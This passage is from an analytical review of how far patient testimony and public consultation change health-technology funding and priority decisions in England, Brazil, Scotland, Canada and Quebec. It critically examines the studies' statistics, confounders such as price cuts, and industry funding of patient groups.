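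This is good evidence that the society influenced the reasoning, but weaker evidence that it caused the reversal, because other things, such as the price, may also have changed after the draft. The final guidance described the evidence for a second drug as "anecdotal", which gives some reason to doubt that this evidence overturned the decision.

Singapore's appraisal body began collecting patients' testimony in 2022. *Does Patient Input Add Value To Healthcare Decision-Making* (Tan and Pearce, 2025) reviewed the first two years. In the first year, 112 responses informed 11 assessments, and in the second, 243 informed 16. Tan and Pearce compared the testimony with committee minutes and published guidance, and concluded that it had reduced uncertainty and added value. They do not report how many recommendations changed, so it is less clear that patients' influence grew than that their participation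 did.

### Why committees discount what patients tell them

All but one of the members Staley and Doherty interviewed worried that patients' statements were not robust evidence. One was concerned about "an ill person who will be pulling on your heartstrings". Members of the procedures committee objected that they often had only a few questionnaires and couldn't tell how typical the patients were. They suspected that one respondent had never undergone the procedure. One member pointed out that people who had survived a procedure were likely to speak well of it.

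Patients who can persuade a committee may not be typical of the patients they represent. The patient expert whom Hashem and colleagues' committee found most persuasive was young, confident and well informed about her condition. She wondered afterwards whether the charity should have sent someone older and more typical. But a more typical patient might have struggled in a large meeting full of technical language, and a committee member said that patients who weren't assertive might not get to speak.

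Committees have asked for more systematic information. Respondents to the rare-disease survey wanted a wider range of experiences, including negative ones, and better data on carers. Staley and Doherty think that turning patients' accounts into formal research could take away their power to challenge assumptions. They have a point about the patient with diarrhoea, whose story was effective because she told it in person.

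Yet in the strongest cases of influence, the committee usually had numbers as well as personal stories. In the insulin glargine appraisal, the committee followed up the patients' story with a survey. The ankylosing spondylitis society sent hundreds of replies. NICE also surveyed users of gammaCore, the headache device. Livingstone and colleagues report that everyone who answered a pilot questionnaire about that appraisal said patients had helped determine the recommendations. A personal story may be the best way to get a committee to notice a problem, but it will probably also want to know how many people have that problem.

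### Money from drug companies

Committees also distrust some patient groups because drug companies fund them. *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment* (Mandeville, Barker and colleagues, 2019) examined 53 organisations that had contributed to 41 NICE appraisals published in 2015 and 2016. It found that 38 of them (72%) had received money from the maker of the treatment or a competitor in the year of the appraisal or the year before. Organisations had received such funding on 92 of the 117 occasions when they contributed (79%).

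Counting makers and competitors separately, Mandeville and colleagues found 144 financial interests, and the committees knew about 30 of them. NICE's rules did not require anyone to disclose 71 of the other 114 to the committees. The rules applied to representatives who gave evidence in person, so an organisation that only sent a written submission did not have to declare anything. NICE would have expected representatives to declare the remaining 43.

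The median organisation got about 3% of its income from the industry, though one got nearly 70% from three companies. Taylor (2019), in *Financial interests of patient organisations*, called the idea that patient groups are in the industry's pocket "a bit of a trope". Taylor, who led an umbrella body for such groups, wanted them to disclose their funding without being shut out.

Nobody knows whether the funding affected NICE's decisions. Mandeville and colleagues tested whether undisclosed interests were associated with approval, but they had too few appraisals to reach a conclusion. They also couldn't compare the opinions of funded and unfunded groups, because every group that commented on draft guidance supported the treatment. This isn't surprising, since NICE consults on a draft only when it is inclined to refuse the treatment, but it means a committee learns very little from a group's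 support. The committee can learn more from details such as which patients can't inject themselves, and it can check those regardless of who paid for the survey.

Gillian Leng, then NICE's deputy chief executive, replied in The BMJ (2019) that the lack of disclosure was unlikely to have compromised any recommendations, because outside academics review the evidence and the public can comment on drafts. She still promised a rapid review of the policy. NICE has since changed its rules to require experts nominated by an organisation to declare any money the organisation has received from the maker of the medicine. NICE argues that anything stricter would be disproportionate, since patient experts don't make the decision and the company itself can attend the meeting.

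Conflicts of interest remain disputed even when they are declared. In 2023, Parvanova and Gentilini's *UK’s NICE must improve its approach to conflicts of interest* criticised the appraisal of semaglutide, Novo Nordisk's obesity drug. NICE had let representatives of two charities take part after they declared payments from the company, as the rules required. Parvanova and Gentilini accept that a rare disease may have only a few experts, all with ties to industry, but they doubt that this is true of obesity. They also want declarations to go back further than 12 months.

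The funding matters even if every patient is sincere. Suppose a company pays a charity to survey its members, and a committee approves the company's drug because of the results. Patients have changed the decision, but perhaps only because the company paid for their views to reach the committee. Patients with equally good arguments against a drug, or for one with no wealthy manufacturer, may never get the same help.

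### How far to trust these reports

Committee members have reasons to overstate patients' influence. They have just listened to someone describe a terrible illness when NICE's own staff ask whether the patient's contribution made a difference, and saying no would feel rude. Filling in the survey forms may also have made the procedures committee pay more attention to patients, as Livingstone and colleagues believe it did.

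Hindsight can have the opposite effect, because once a committee has accepted a point, its members may feel they knew it all along. One respondent wrote that the patients' comments on mesh "supported what [the respondent] thought already". This may be true, or the comments may have made the respondent more confident. For patients, hindsight probably depends on the result, because it is easier to believe that a speech mattered if the committee then approved the drug.

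The surveys don't show which bias is larger, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The differences between answers on the same form are more informative. Courtesy would inflate both the 44% who said patients helped them interpret evidence and the 7% who said patients changed the recommendation, but it can't easily explain why so many members reported no impact. Still, courtesy may exaggerate the gap, because a polite member who thought the testimony was useless could say it had "provided context" without implying that the committee would otherwise have made the wrong decision.

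Respondents also disagreed about what counted as impact. Some members of the procedures committee said that patients had no impact because they agreed with the published studies. Others said that patients had supplied new evidence, and gave the same agreement as their reason. Rasburn acknowledges in *WHERE CAN PATIENTS HAVE AN IMPACT* (2026) that NICE had no single definition of impact. NICE published one in April 2026, after consulting on a list of 21 ways patients might make a difference.

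A shared definition should make future surveys easier to compare, but members will still have to guess what they would have decided without patients. None of these studies asked members to record a provisional view before the patients spoke and another afterwards. Lammons (2025) found the same weakness in studies of patient involvement in medical research, which most often measured its effects by asking researchers and contributors for their opinions of them. A randomised trial in Quebec is a rare exception because it had a control group. Without one, it is hard to tell who is right when members disagree about whether patients changed a recommendation.

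## What the record of funding decisions shows

When a committee makes a preliminary recommendation before the public comments, researchers can compare it with the final decision without relying on anyone's memory. In Brazil, about one in eight final decisions differed from the preliminary recommendation, nearly always by changing a refusal to an approval, and changes were more common when many patients had written in. In Scotland, most medicines that are initially refused and then discussed at a meeting with patients and clinicians are eventually funded. But companies often cut their prices at the same stage, and patients have most reason to speak up just after a committee has refused a treatment. No study has yet separated patients' influence from these two factors.

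### Ten years of consultations in Brazil

Conitec, the committee that advises Brazil's health ministry on what the public health service should fund, usually posts its preliminary recommendations online for anyone to comment on. Its staff summarise the comments, with no official guidelines on how to analyse them, and the committee then makes its final recommendation.

*Does patient and public involvement impact public health decision-making* (Lopes, Novaes and De Soárez, 2023) examines all 479 Conitec assessments that ended between 2012 and 2021. Conitec held consultations on 400 of them and received 196,483 contributions, half from patients and their families or representatives. It then changed 53 recommendations (13%), and 51 of these ended in approval. One was for rapid-acting insulin in type 1 diabetes. The ministry followed the final recommendation in all 479 cases, so these changes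 decided what patients could get.

Some of the 53 would probably have changed without patients' comments, so those comments reversed at most 13%. This figure excludes any influence patients had on the preliminary recommendation or on the conditions attached to an approval.

Lopes and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the 53. They classed patient participation as heavy if patients and their families sent at least 100 contributions. They chose 100 because the median consultation received 80 contributions in total, and they used the same cut-off for health professionals. Heavy patient participation had an odds ratio of 3.87 for a change, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.33 to 13.35. Nothing else in their model had a clear association with a change.

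An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. Suppose Conitec changes 10% of its recommendations when few patients write in. The odds of a change are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.87 gives odds of 0.43, or a probability of 0.43 / 1.43 = 30%. In this example, changes would be three times as common with heavy participation, not "nearly four times" as Lopes and colleagues put it. The two ends of the confidence interval would give probabilities of 13% and 60%, so the association could be very small or very large.

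The cut-off also puts a consultation with 100 contributions from patients in the same group as one with tens of thousands. Lopes and colleagues describe their result as a dose–response relationship, but comparing two groups can't show whether 10,000 comments have more effect than 200.

The advocates of patient involvement do have some support here, because heavy participation by professionals, or by all contributors together, had no clear association with a change (odds ratios of 1.07 and 1.22). Any consultation with 100 contributions from patients also has at least 100 overall, so the odds ratio of 3.87 for patients in effect compares busy consultations where patients wrote a lot with busy ones where they didn't. The number of contributions alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Patients' knowledge might, but Lopes and colleagues did not analyse what anyone wrote, and the explanation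 could also be which decisions patients choose to write about.

### Refusals attract patients and leave room for reversal

The model adjusts for the type of technology, the disease, who applied and how many contributions each group sent. It does not adjust for whether the preliminary recommendation was a refusal, which is a serious gap because 51 of the 53 changes began with one. After a positive recommendation, patients have little reason to organise a campaign, and the committee will seldom hear a reason to change its decision.

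The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many preliminary recommendations were refusals. Conitec approved 264 of the 479 technologies and held no consultation on 79. *Patient and public involvement in health technology decision-making processes in Brazil* (Lopes, Novaes and de Soárez, 2020) reports that 58 of the 70 recommendations Conitec had made without consultation by 2018 were approvals. If that share held for all 79, Conitec finally approved about 200 of the 400 technologies it consulted on. Of those 200, 51 had initially been refused, and two other technologies went from approval to refusal, so there were about 150 initial approvals and 250 initial refusals. On this estimate, Conitec reversed about one refusal in five and one approval in 75.

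Because Conitec reverses refusals and approvals at such different rates, patients could appear influential even if it ignored them. Suppose it reverses one refusal in five regardless of what patients write, and never reverses an approval. Suppose also that patients write in large numbers about 120 of the 250 refusals but only 30 of the 150 approvals. Conitec would then change 24 of the 150 recommendations with heavy participation (16%) and 26 of the other 250 (10%), an odds ratio of 1.6.

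That is well below 3.87 but inside the confidence interval, and a more lopsided pattern of writing would raise it. Lopes and colleagues could largely remove the problem by repeating their analysis on the refusals alone.

Price is also missing from the model. Companies and other private applicants made 38% of all requests but accounted for 62% of the changed recommendations (33 of 53). A company can lower its price after a refusal, which a government department that applied for someone else's drug can't do. If the discounted drugs are also the ones with active patient groups, some of which the drugs' makers fund, the model's estimate of patients' influence will include the effect of the discounts.

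The model also leaves out the year. Changes became more common from 2017, after Conitec introduced simpler forms and plain-language summaries and many more people began to write in. The extra comments may have changed the committee's mind, or the committee may have become more willing to reconsider for other reasons over the same years. In the earlier study, Conitec had changed four of the ten recommendations with the largest consultations, compared with about one in nine of all those it consulted on. Ten is a very small number, and the result fits either explanation.

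Participation has since fallen. In the conference abstract *Análise das Contribuições em Consultas Públicas sobre Temas Avaliados pela Conitec*, Zocrato, Reis and colleagues (2025) report that the average consultation received about 699 contributions in 2021 and 338 in 2024, excluding the very largest consultations. They add that campaigns by groups with specific interests can drive participation. Contributors also aren't representative of Brazil's population. In the ten-year study, 71% of individual contributors described themselves as white, and only a fifth of contributions came from the north and northeast.

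### What happened to nusinersen

Nusinersen, made by Biogen, treats spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens and paralyses the muscles. Untreated babies with type 1, the most severe common form, often die before age two. The drug's consultation was the largest in the ten-year study, and its history shows how much a comparison of preliminary and final recommendations can miss.

| Consultation | Preliminary recommendation | Contributions | Final recommendation |
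|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, type 1 | Refuse | 36,972 | Refuse |
| 2019, type 1 | Approve, with limits on age and on delay before treatment | 41,787 | Approve, without those limits |
| 2025, type 3 | Refuse | 2,660 | Refuse |

In *A incorporação do nusinersena no Sistema Único de Saúde*, Caetano, Hauegen and Osorio-de-Castro reconstructed the first two rounds. In August 2018, Conitec proposed to refuse nusinersen because the clinical evidence was weak and the cost, around R$1 billion, could threaten the health service's finances. Of the 36,972 contributions, all but 868 came on the form for experiences and opinions. Conitec called them important but found no new evidence in them, and voted unanimously to keep the refusal.

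The ministry's secretary for science and technology, who had the power to decide, then asked the government's lawyers about overruling the committee. They warned that this would be legally risky and advised a new submission. Biogen applied in January 2019, and in March Conitec proposed to approve the drug for babies under seven months old who began treatment within 13 weeks of diagnosis. It also wanted Biogen to donate each patient's first three doses.

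This time the consultation lasted ten days. Of the 41,787 contributions, 17,561 were duplicates, blank or about something else, and 3,793 had identical text. A week after the consultation closed, Conitec unanimously approved the drug. It dropped the limits on age and delay, and replaced the donation with a plan to negotiate the price.

Lopes and colleagues count this consultation as having changed nothing, because Conitec had already proposed to approve the drug. Dropping the restrictions still made more children eligible. That change can't be attributed to patients alone, since Biogen had also objected to the restrictions and refused to donate the doses.

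The more important change was from refusal in 2018 to approval in 2019, and Caetano and colleagues found neither new evidence nor a lower price to justify it. They think the ministry wanted to bypass the committee and make the decision political. The ministry was also under pressure from the courts, which had already ordered treatment for individual patients. The federal government spent about R$143 million on 614 vials to comply with these orders between January 2018 and April 2019. If patients changed the decision, they may have done so more through judges and politicians than through the consultation.

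The comparison misses this change because it happened between two separate assessments. The 2018 round is probably missing from the ten-year figures too. The study covered only assessments with a published decision, and Conitec's website lists the ministry's request as closed at the applicant's request. If so, the figures leave out a refusal that almost 37,000 contributions failed to reverse. They also show the ministry always agreeing with the committee only because they exclude the case in which it most wanted to disagree.

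Type 3 spinal muscular atrophy is a milder form of the disease, in which people usually learn to walk but may later lose the ability. The Ministério da Saúde (2021) refused to fund nusinersen for it but allowed a new assessment if new facts emerged. Biogen applied again, and *Nusinersena para o tratamento de atrofia muscular espinhal (AME) 5q tipo 3* (Ramos and Portugal, 2025) describes what followed.

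Conitec heard from a patient it had chosen by lot from ten applicants. He declared no links to the drug industry. He had obtained nusinersen through the courts in 2021, when he was falling often, close to needing a wheelchair and thinking of leaving university. After starting treatment, he could walk distances he previously couldn't manage without support. In the consultation, 98.9% of contributions supported funding, and Biogen raised its proposed discount from 17% to 24%.

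Conitec still refused the drug in December 2025. Few studies had compared patients who took it with patients who didn't, nobody was sure how many people would be eligible, and even with the first discount the estimated cost was at least R$515 million over five years. The contributions had not substantially reduced these uncertainties. This is only one case, but a patient's testimony, overwhelming support and a price cut were not enough to overcome weak evidence and a high cost.

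### Scotland's meetings after a refusal

Since 2014, the Scottish Medicines Consortium, which advises the NHS in Scotland on new medicines, has given patients an extra hearing on medicines for rare conditions or for people near the end of life. If the consortium's New Drugs Committee advises against such a medicine, the company can ask for a Patient and Clinician Engagement meeting. At the meeting, patient groups and clinicians describe benefits that the QALY doesn't fully capture, and the consortium considers a summary before deciding.

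The consortium then accepts most of these medicines, at least for restricted use. *Amplifying the Patient Voice* (Horsburgh, Chapin and Leach, 2023), a conference abstract from the consultancy Red Thread Market Access, counts 229 appraisals with a meeting up to June 2023. The consortium accepted 107 of the medicines (47%) in full and 78 (34%) for restricted use, and rejected 35 (15%). Most of the rest received interim acceptance.

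But 175 of the 229 appraisals (76%) included a price discount. Horsburgh and colleagues argue that the other 54 (24%) show that meetings help with or without a discount. They don't say how many of those 54 medicines succeeded, and all 35 rejections could have been among them. Even then, 19 medicines would have avoided rejection without a discount, so discounts can't explain every success. The consortium's greater tolerance of high costs at this stage could explain the rest.

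The abstract's figures also call for some caution, because it reports three meetings in 2014 and about 17 to 20 a year from 2015 to 2022, which add up to far fewer than 229.

*Impact of Patient and Clinician Engagement (PACE) Meetings on Scottish Medicines Consortium* (Belgaied, Fourati and Caban, 2024), a newer abstract from the consultancies InovIntell and Assignity, shows how misleading a simple comparison of approval rates would be. Between January 2020 and June 2024, the consortium approved 101 of the 117 medicines that had a meeting (86%), including five on an interim basis, and 26 of the 27 that were of an eligible type but had no meeting (96%).

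These figures do not show that patients harmed a medicine's chances. Companies can request a meeting only after an initial refusal, so most of the 27 medicines without a meeting had presumably received favourable advice at the start. Ignoring the committee's first decision makes patients look harmful here, and the same omission may exaggerate their influence in Brazil. Belgaied and colleagues attribute the change after meetings to patients and clinicians, but they report nothing about price. A fair comparison would need medicines that went ahead without a meeting after an initial refusal.

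*Cancer drug funding decisions in Scotland* (Morrell, Wordsworth and colleagues, 2017) is the most careful study of these meetings. It covers the first two years of decisions under the new system, from October 2014 to September 2016. Of 59 submissions for cancer drugs, 53 went through the extra stage, which the paper treats as a sign of an initial refusal. The consortium eventually funded 38 of the 53, at least for some patients.

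The meetings can't be credited with all 38. The consortium approved 54% of cancer submissions in the two years before the reform and 75% in the two years after. At the old rate, it would have approved about 32 of the 59 instead of 44, and that difference of 12 was not statistically significant.

The gap between 38 and 12 may have arisen because the reform changed what an initial refusal meant. Initial refusals became much more common than expected from the old rejection rate. Morrell and colleagues suggest that the New Drugs Committee may have become more willing to say no once a refusal gave the company a chance to improve its offer and patients a chance to speak. They also suggest that companies may have begun submitting more expensive drugs because they expected more flexibility. If an initial refusal is partly an invitation to negotiate, its reversal is weak evidence of what would have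 happened without patients.

Morrell and colleagues also read the summaries of 45 meetings. Speakers talked about side effects in 31 meetings, a poor prognosis in 30 and the lack of other treatments in 30. They mentioned convenience, which the economic models usually leave out, in 23. The researchers found no clear relationship between the points people raised and the consortium's decisions.

This counts against the idea that certain arguments reliably win cases, but it doesn't show the meetings were useless. The meetings followed a set structure and the summaries followed a template, so they tended to resemble one another. Counting topics also doesn't show how persuasive each account was. The reform also introduced the meetings at the same time as the chance to offer a new discount and the looser cost limits, so Morrell and colleagues could not tell which had made the difference. They wanted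 the consortium to explain how it used what patients told it.

### How well cost-effectiveness predicts NICE's decisions

In England, economists have modelled NICE's decisions statistically to try to work out what influences them. Helen Dakin and two colleagues published an early model in 2006, covering NICE's first few years. They found that when a patient group had made a submission, NICE was more likely to recommend a treatment for routine use than for restricted use. They reported no such effect on outright rejection.

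A larger study, funded by a group of drug companies, did not confirm the effect. In *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2013) split 229 appraisals into 763 decisions, each about a particular treatment for a particular group of patients. About 430 of these had cost-effectiveness ratios usable in their models, and the ratio alone correctly predicted 82% of those.

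NICE said yes in 67% of these decisions, so always guessing yes would have been right that often, which makes the ratio's overall accuracy less impressive. The ratio predicted approvals (93% correct) much better than rejections (59%). Adding many more variables raised the overall accuracy to between 85% and 87%.

The odds ratio for approval with a patient submission was 0.96, where 1 means no effect. The confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 9.57, so the data are compatible with submissions greatly reducing or greatly increasing the chance of approval. The interval is so wide because almost every decision had a patient submission. Patient groups had submitted evidence for 280 of the 287 approvals and 139 of the 141 rejections, which left only nine decisions without one for comparison. The study therefore can't show whether submissions matter, or whether good ones matter more than bad ones.

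Controlling for the cost-effectiveness ratio may also hide some of patients' influence. If testimony raises the estimated benefit of a treatment, as it seems to have done for insulin glargine, the ratio falls, and a model like this will attribute any resulting approval to cost-effectiveness. The 82% therefore shows that NICE's decisions usually agree with its cost-effectiveness estimates, but not how the committee arrived at them.

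NICE also approved more expensive treatments than its published range suggested. The range at the time was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, but Dakin and colleagues estimated that a treatment had an even chance of approval at between £39,000 and £44,000. Something other than the standard calculation must have led NICE to approve some treatments, possibly patients' accounts, the severity of the disease or benefits the QALY leaves out. The researchers may also have picked the wrong ratio for some decisions, since NICE often considered several.

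Case studies provide better evidence that patients can help get a treatment funded despite a poor cost-effectiveness ratio. In *The normative grounds for NICE decision-making*, Charlton (2022) reviewed 29 studies of decisions and the influence of patients and other stakeholders on them. He called the statistical evidence mixed but found several cases in which these groups had influenced a decision. One was interferon beta, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. A committee member described it to researchers as "one of the least cost-effective drugs there is" and attributed its approval to pressure on the government from patient groups and clinicians. As with nusinersen in Brazil, the political campaign seems to have mattered more than the evidence patients gave to the committee.

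Charlton notes that 15 of the 29 studies covered only appraisals completed before 2009, and NICE has changed its methods considerably since then.

### Following patients' points through the documents

Jalan, Shan and Owens-Smith tried to measure patients' influence at NICE by reading its published guidance from 30 appraisals of treatments for conditions other than cancer. Their 2025 conference abstract from the consultancy Red Nucleus, *What Is the Impact of Patient Voice on NICE Recommendations*, rated patients' impact as high in about 30% of the appraisals, moderate in about 40%, and low or unclear in about 25%.

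The rating was high if the final guidance mentioned patients' input and that input had helped shape the recommendation. It was moderate if the guidance mentioned the input but did not treat it as central. These ratings depend on NICE's own account of its reasoning, which is a weak basis for judging influence, given what Hashem and colleagues heard in its private sessions.

The figures are also slightly inconsistent. A high or moderate rating required a mention in the final guidance, and about 70% of the appraisals received one of these ratings, but only about 60% of the guidance documents cited patients' insights. Jalan and colleagues conclude that patients' effect on the final recommendation remains uncertain.

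In a more informative study, *Patients’ perspectives can be integrated in health technology assessments* (2016), Berglas, Jutai and colleagues followed individual points from patient groups' submissions through each stage of the Common Drug Review, which advises Canada's public drug plans. Most of the researchers worked for the agency that runs the review, so they could read confidential reports. They identified 119 points in 30 assessments completed between 2012 and 2014.

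Of the 119 points, 89 appeared in the plans that set out what each assessment would examine. The drug trials had data on 61, and the expert committee mentioned 67 in its published recommendations. These included 41 of the 55 points about survival, symptoms and general health, but only four of the 15 about longer-term consequences, such as being able to work, see friends or avoid further disease. Two groups raised independence from carers, which appeared in none of the plans, trial data or recommendations.

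Given this pattern, patients' influence looks smaller than the totals suggest. Any competent assessor of an epilepsy drug would look at seizures, so finding seizures in both a patient submission and a recommendation is weak evidence that patients influenced the recommendation. The points that patients were most likely to add tended to be left out of the recommendations, partly because of what drug companies had chosen to measure in their trials years earlier. About three-quarters of the points in the recommendations had trial data behind them.

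In four assessments, the committee mentioned a point raised by patients that was in neither the assessment plan nor the trial data. One was the need for a simple treatment regimen, and another was the value of an oral drug. Committee members may have got these points from the patient submissions, though Berglas and colleagues acknowledge that a clinical expert could also have raised them.

None of this shows that a recommendation changed. Berglas and colleagues cite two outside analyses that compared the review's decisions before and after it began inviting patient submissions in 2010. Both found no change in the proportion of drugs it recommended. This result is consistent with both tokenism and a change in how the committee read its evidence. The submissions could even have influenced some decisions without changing the proportion, because the drugs under review, their prices and the evidence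 for them were changing at the same time.

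## What happened when patient involvement was tested against a control group

In 2010 and 2011, researchers in Quebec had three communities choose health priorities with patients and three choose them without. The communities that involved patients chose different priorities from the others, and professionals there moved towards some of what patients wanted. This is better evidence of influence than the Brazilian odds ratio, because patients did not choose which decisions to take part in. But the trial was small, and priorities are probably easier to change than a decision about whether to fund a drug.

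### Six communities in Quebec

*Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial built around a real decision in Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of about 145,000 people. The regional health authority required the local health centres in all six of the region's communities to choose priorities for preventing and treating chronic diseases such as diabetes. These priorities would go into the centres' contracts with the authority.

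The centres had to choose from a menu of 37 quality indicators, which are measures of how well a service works, such as the percentage of family doctors who accept new patients. According to the trial's protocol, *Target for improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2011), the researchers collected 1,489 existing indicators, and a panel of two doctors, two managers and an information specialist helped shorten the list, partly by asking whether local information systems could measure each one. After a pilot, the researchers added two items that patients and professionals had suggested, on stress and on links with community organisations.

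The trial recruited 83 patients and 89 professionals. About a fifth of the "patients" had no chronic condition, because the priorities also covered prevention. In every community, the patients spent a day discussing their experiences and learning about local services, then each voted for five indicators. After these votes, the researchers randomly assigned three communities to involve patients in the decision and three to leave it to professionals.

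In the first three communities, 44 professionals saw the patients' votes and deliberated with 17 of the patients for two days. In the other three, 45 professionals deliberated among themselves for two days without seeing the patients' votes. At the end, everyone at the meetings chose five indicators again.

At the start, patients cared more than professionals about access to primary care, respect and empathy, time with the doctor and the cost of treatment. By the end, the communities with patients put more weight on access, support for self-care, patients' part in clinical decisions and links with community organisations, which was one of the two items added after the pilot. The communities without patients put more weight on reducing emergency visits, cooperation between healthcare organisations and the technical quality of care for single diseases.

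The clearest sign of patients' influence concerns prompt appointments, their second-highest priority. Professionals who deliberated with patients moved towards this indicator, while none of the professionals in the other communities chose it. Patients also moved towards self-care support, which professionals favoured, and away from respect and empathy, which few professionals had supported.

Involving patients added 17% to the cost of the process, or about $9,400 per community, mostly to recruit patients, pay them, and cover their meals and travel. Reaching agreement took 10% longer. Professionals in both groups said they intended to act on the chosen indicators, with no detectable difference between the groups. Patients therefore don't seem to have pushed professionals into priorities they would ignore, although the trial may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

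### What the 41% means

The trial's main outcome measure was agreement between patients and professionals. Boivin and colleagues ranked the 37 indicators by the share of patients who chose each one, did the same for professionals, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Communities | Correlation at the start | Correlation at the end | Change |
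|---|---|---|---|
| With patients | 0.27 | 0.69 | +0.42 |
| Without patients | 0.18 | 0.19 | +0.01 |

The paper reports this as a 41% increase in agreement, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 58%. The 41% is the difference between the two changes, 0.42 − 0.01 = 0.41, written as a percentage. It does not mean that patients and professionals agreed on 41% more of the indicators.

If no indicators are tied, a correlation of r between two rankings of 37 items means that an item's positions on the two lists typically differ by √(228 × (1 − r)) places. The gap between patients' and professionals' rankings shrank from about 13 places to about 8 in the communities that involved patients, and stayed at about 14 in the others. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 15 places, so the two groups' rankings had very little in common at the start.

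This large increase in agreement doesn't measure how much patients changed professionals' views, because some of it came from patients moving toward the professionals' views. People who have just spent two days trying to agree also tend to vote alike, and patients in the other communities had no such meeting.

The comparison of final priorities has a similar problem because the totals for the first three communities seem to include the patients' own votes. Patients cast 17 of about 61 votes there, so an indicator could rise without any professional changing their mind. The result on prompt appointments is more convincing because the professionals themselves changed their minds.

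### Weaknesses of the trial

Six communities can be divided into a patient group and a control group of three each in only 20 ways. Even if patients made no difference, the three communities with the most agreement would all land in the patient group one time in 20. Boivin and colleagues report stronger statistical evidence than this, but it depends on a model of how votes cluster within communities, and three communities per group are too few to check that model well.

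The 17 patients who deliberated were also better educated and somewhat healthier than the 83 who voted. Among those who deliberated, 59% had been to college or university, compared with 42% of the voters, and none had left education after primary school. They had a day of preparation and an expert moderator, and received $100 a day. Each deliberated alongside several other patients, whereas a NICE meeting has one or two patient experts.

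In a separate article in The Milbank Quarterly, Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014) analysed video recordings of 14 of the meetings. They concluded that patients' influence depended on their credibility, legitimacy and power. Preparation and data about the local population helped to make patients credible, a balanced mix of participants gave them legitimacy, and small groups with a skilled moderator reduced the professionals' advantage in power. This is plausible, but the trial didn't vary these features one at a time, so it can't show which mattered.

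The project also had unusually strong official support. Boivin, the lead researcher, was a medical adviser to the regional health authority, and the protocol called for a representative of the authority to attend the final meetings. Patients might achieve much less at a reluctant institution that had not invited them.

The trial also stopped at the choice of priorities. It did not measure whether anyone in the first three communities got an appointment sooner.

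### Seeing patients' views without meeting them

Professionals in the first three communities both saw the patients' votes and met patients, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Under the protocol, once the main data were in, the researchers would try to separate them by showing professionals in the other communities how their local patients had voted and asking them to choose again. The main paper on the results does not report these later choices.

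Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, tested something similar by questionnaire. Patients and professionals rated how important it was to measure certain outcomes of bowel cancer surgery and breast reconstruction, or to give patients certain information before oesophageal cancer surgery. Before rating the items again, half saw only their own group's ratings and the other half saw both groups'.

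Seeing both sets of ratings brought patients and professionals closer to agreement. Those who saw both agreed on whether to keep 74% of the bowel surgery items, compared with 65% for those who saw only their own group's ratings. The figures were 94% and 82% for breast reconstruction, and 78% and 65% for the oesophagus, though the oesophagus comparison is rougher because the two halves had answered different questionnaires.

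Patients' views can therefore have some effect on paper, but professionals' views affected patients too. Among bowel cancer patients who saw only other patients' ratings, 79% rated passing blood as essential to measure, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' lower ratings. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients did, yet patients who saw those ratings were less likely to call it essential than those who didn't. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

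### Two panels for one guideline

*Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development* (Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues, 2018) reports a smaller experiment with the American Academy of Neurology. The academy was planning a guideline on amyloid PET, a brain scan that can help to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. Two panels of eight spent a day drafting the questions that the guideline would answer. One panel included a person with mild cognitive impairment, two people caring for their spouses and an advocate from the Alzheimer's Association. The other had four more doctors instead. The doctors drew sealed envelopes for their panel assignments.

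The panels identified the same three groups of people to study and largely the same benefits and harms. The main difference was in the outcomes. The doctors-only panel wanted to know how accurately a scan predicted a later diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. The panel with patients wanted to know who would develop cognitive impairment within one, three, five, ten and 15 years, and how fast they would decline. The person with cognitive impairment had asked for this kind of information, explaining, "I've got to plan my life based on what you can tell me."

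A change like this could matter later, because Berglas and colleagues' Canadian study suggests that an outcome nobody asks about at the start may never come up.

But each arm of this experiment had only one panel, and any two panels would probably have produced somewhat different questions. Doctors on the panel with patients also asked for specific time points. The doctors-only panel was more attentive to patients in some respects. It wrote a question about how a scan affects costs and quality of life, which the other panel chose to leave out, and it was the only one to suggest a tool to help patients and doctors decide together. The panel with patients met for 76 minutes longer, partly because the doctors-only panel forgot to write plain-language versions of its questions.

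### Other controlled studies

Wiles, Kay and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services*, found 23 randomised trials published up to February 2020, most with a fairly high risk of bias. They counted five as health policy trials, including the Quebec trial and the guideline experiment. Two more of these, with 46 and 1,774 participants, mainly measured how taking part changed lay people's own priorities, knowledge or attitudes. In the fifth, mental health services that former patients had helped to plan did better than services planned without them on every measure except employment and medication use.

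The most important health benefit in the review comes from four trials in Bangladesh, Nepal and Vietnam, where local people, including women's groups, helped design and run programmes for pregnant women. Newborn babies were 16% less likely to die than under programmes designed without local people (95% confidence interval 9% to 23%). Mothers' deaths did not fall overall. The trials compared whole programmes, so they can't separate the effect of letting local people make decisions from the effect of the care and advice.

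Lay people can also change a document without making it work better. In one trial that Wiles and colleagues reviewed, potential participants helped write a consent form for a medical study. People who received it understood the study no better than those who received the investigators' version.

*The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes* (Sharma, Knox and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 32 papers on patients who advise clinics, hospitals and health services. Half were case studies, and the only randomised trial was the one in Quebec.

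Three newer studies of guidelines describe patient involvement but don't test its effects by comparing groups that had patients with groups that didn't. Pfisterer‐Heise, Orduhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient involvement in the development of clinical practice guidelines in Germany*, studied whether and how German guideline groups involve patients. Bryant, Thomas and Sanders (2026), in *Patient and Public Involvement Reporting Consistency*, checked how 24 guidelines from four countries reported patient involvement. Orduhan, Pfisterer‐Heise and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Involvement in the Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, interviewed patient representatives.

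### Why priorities may be easier to change than funding decisions

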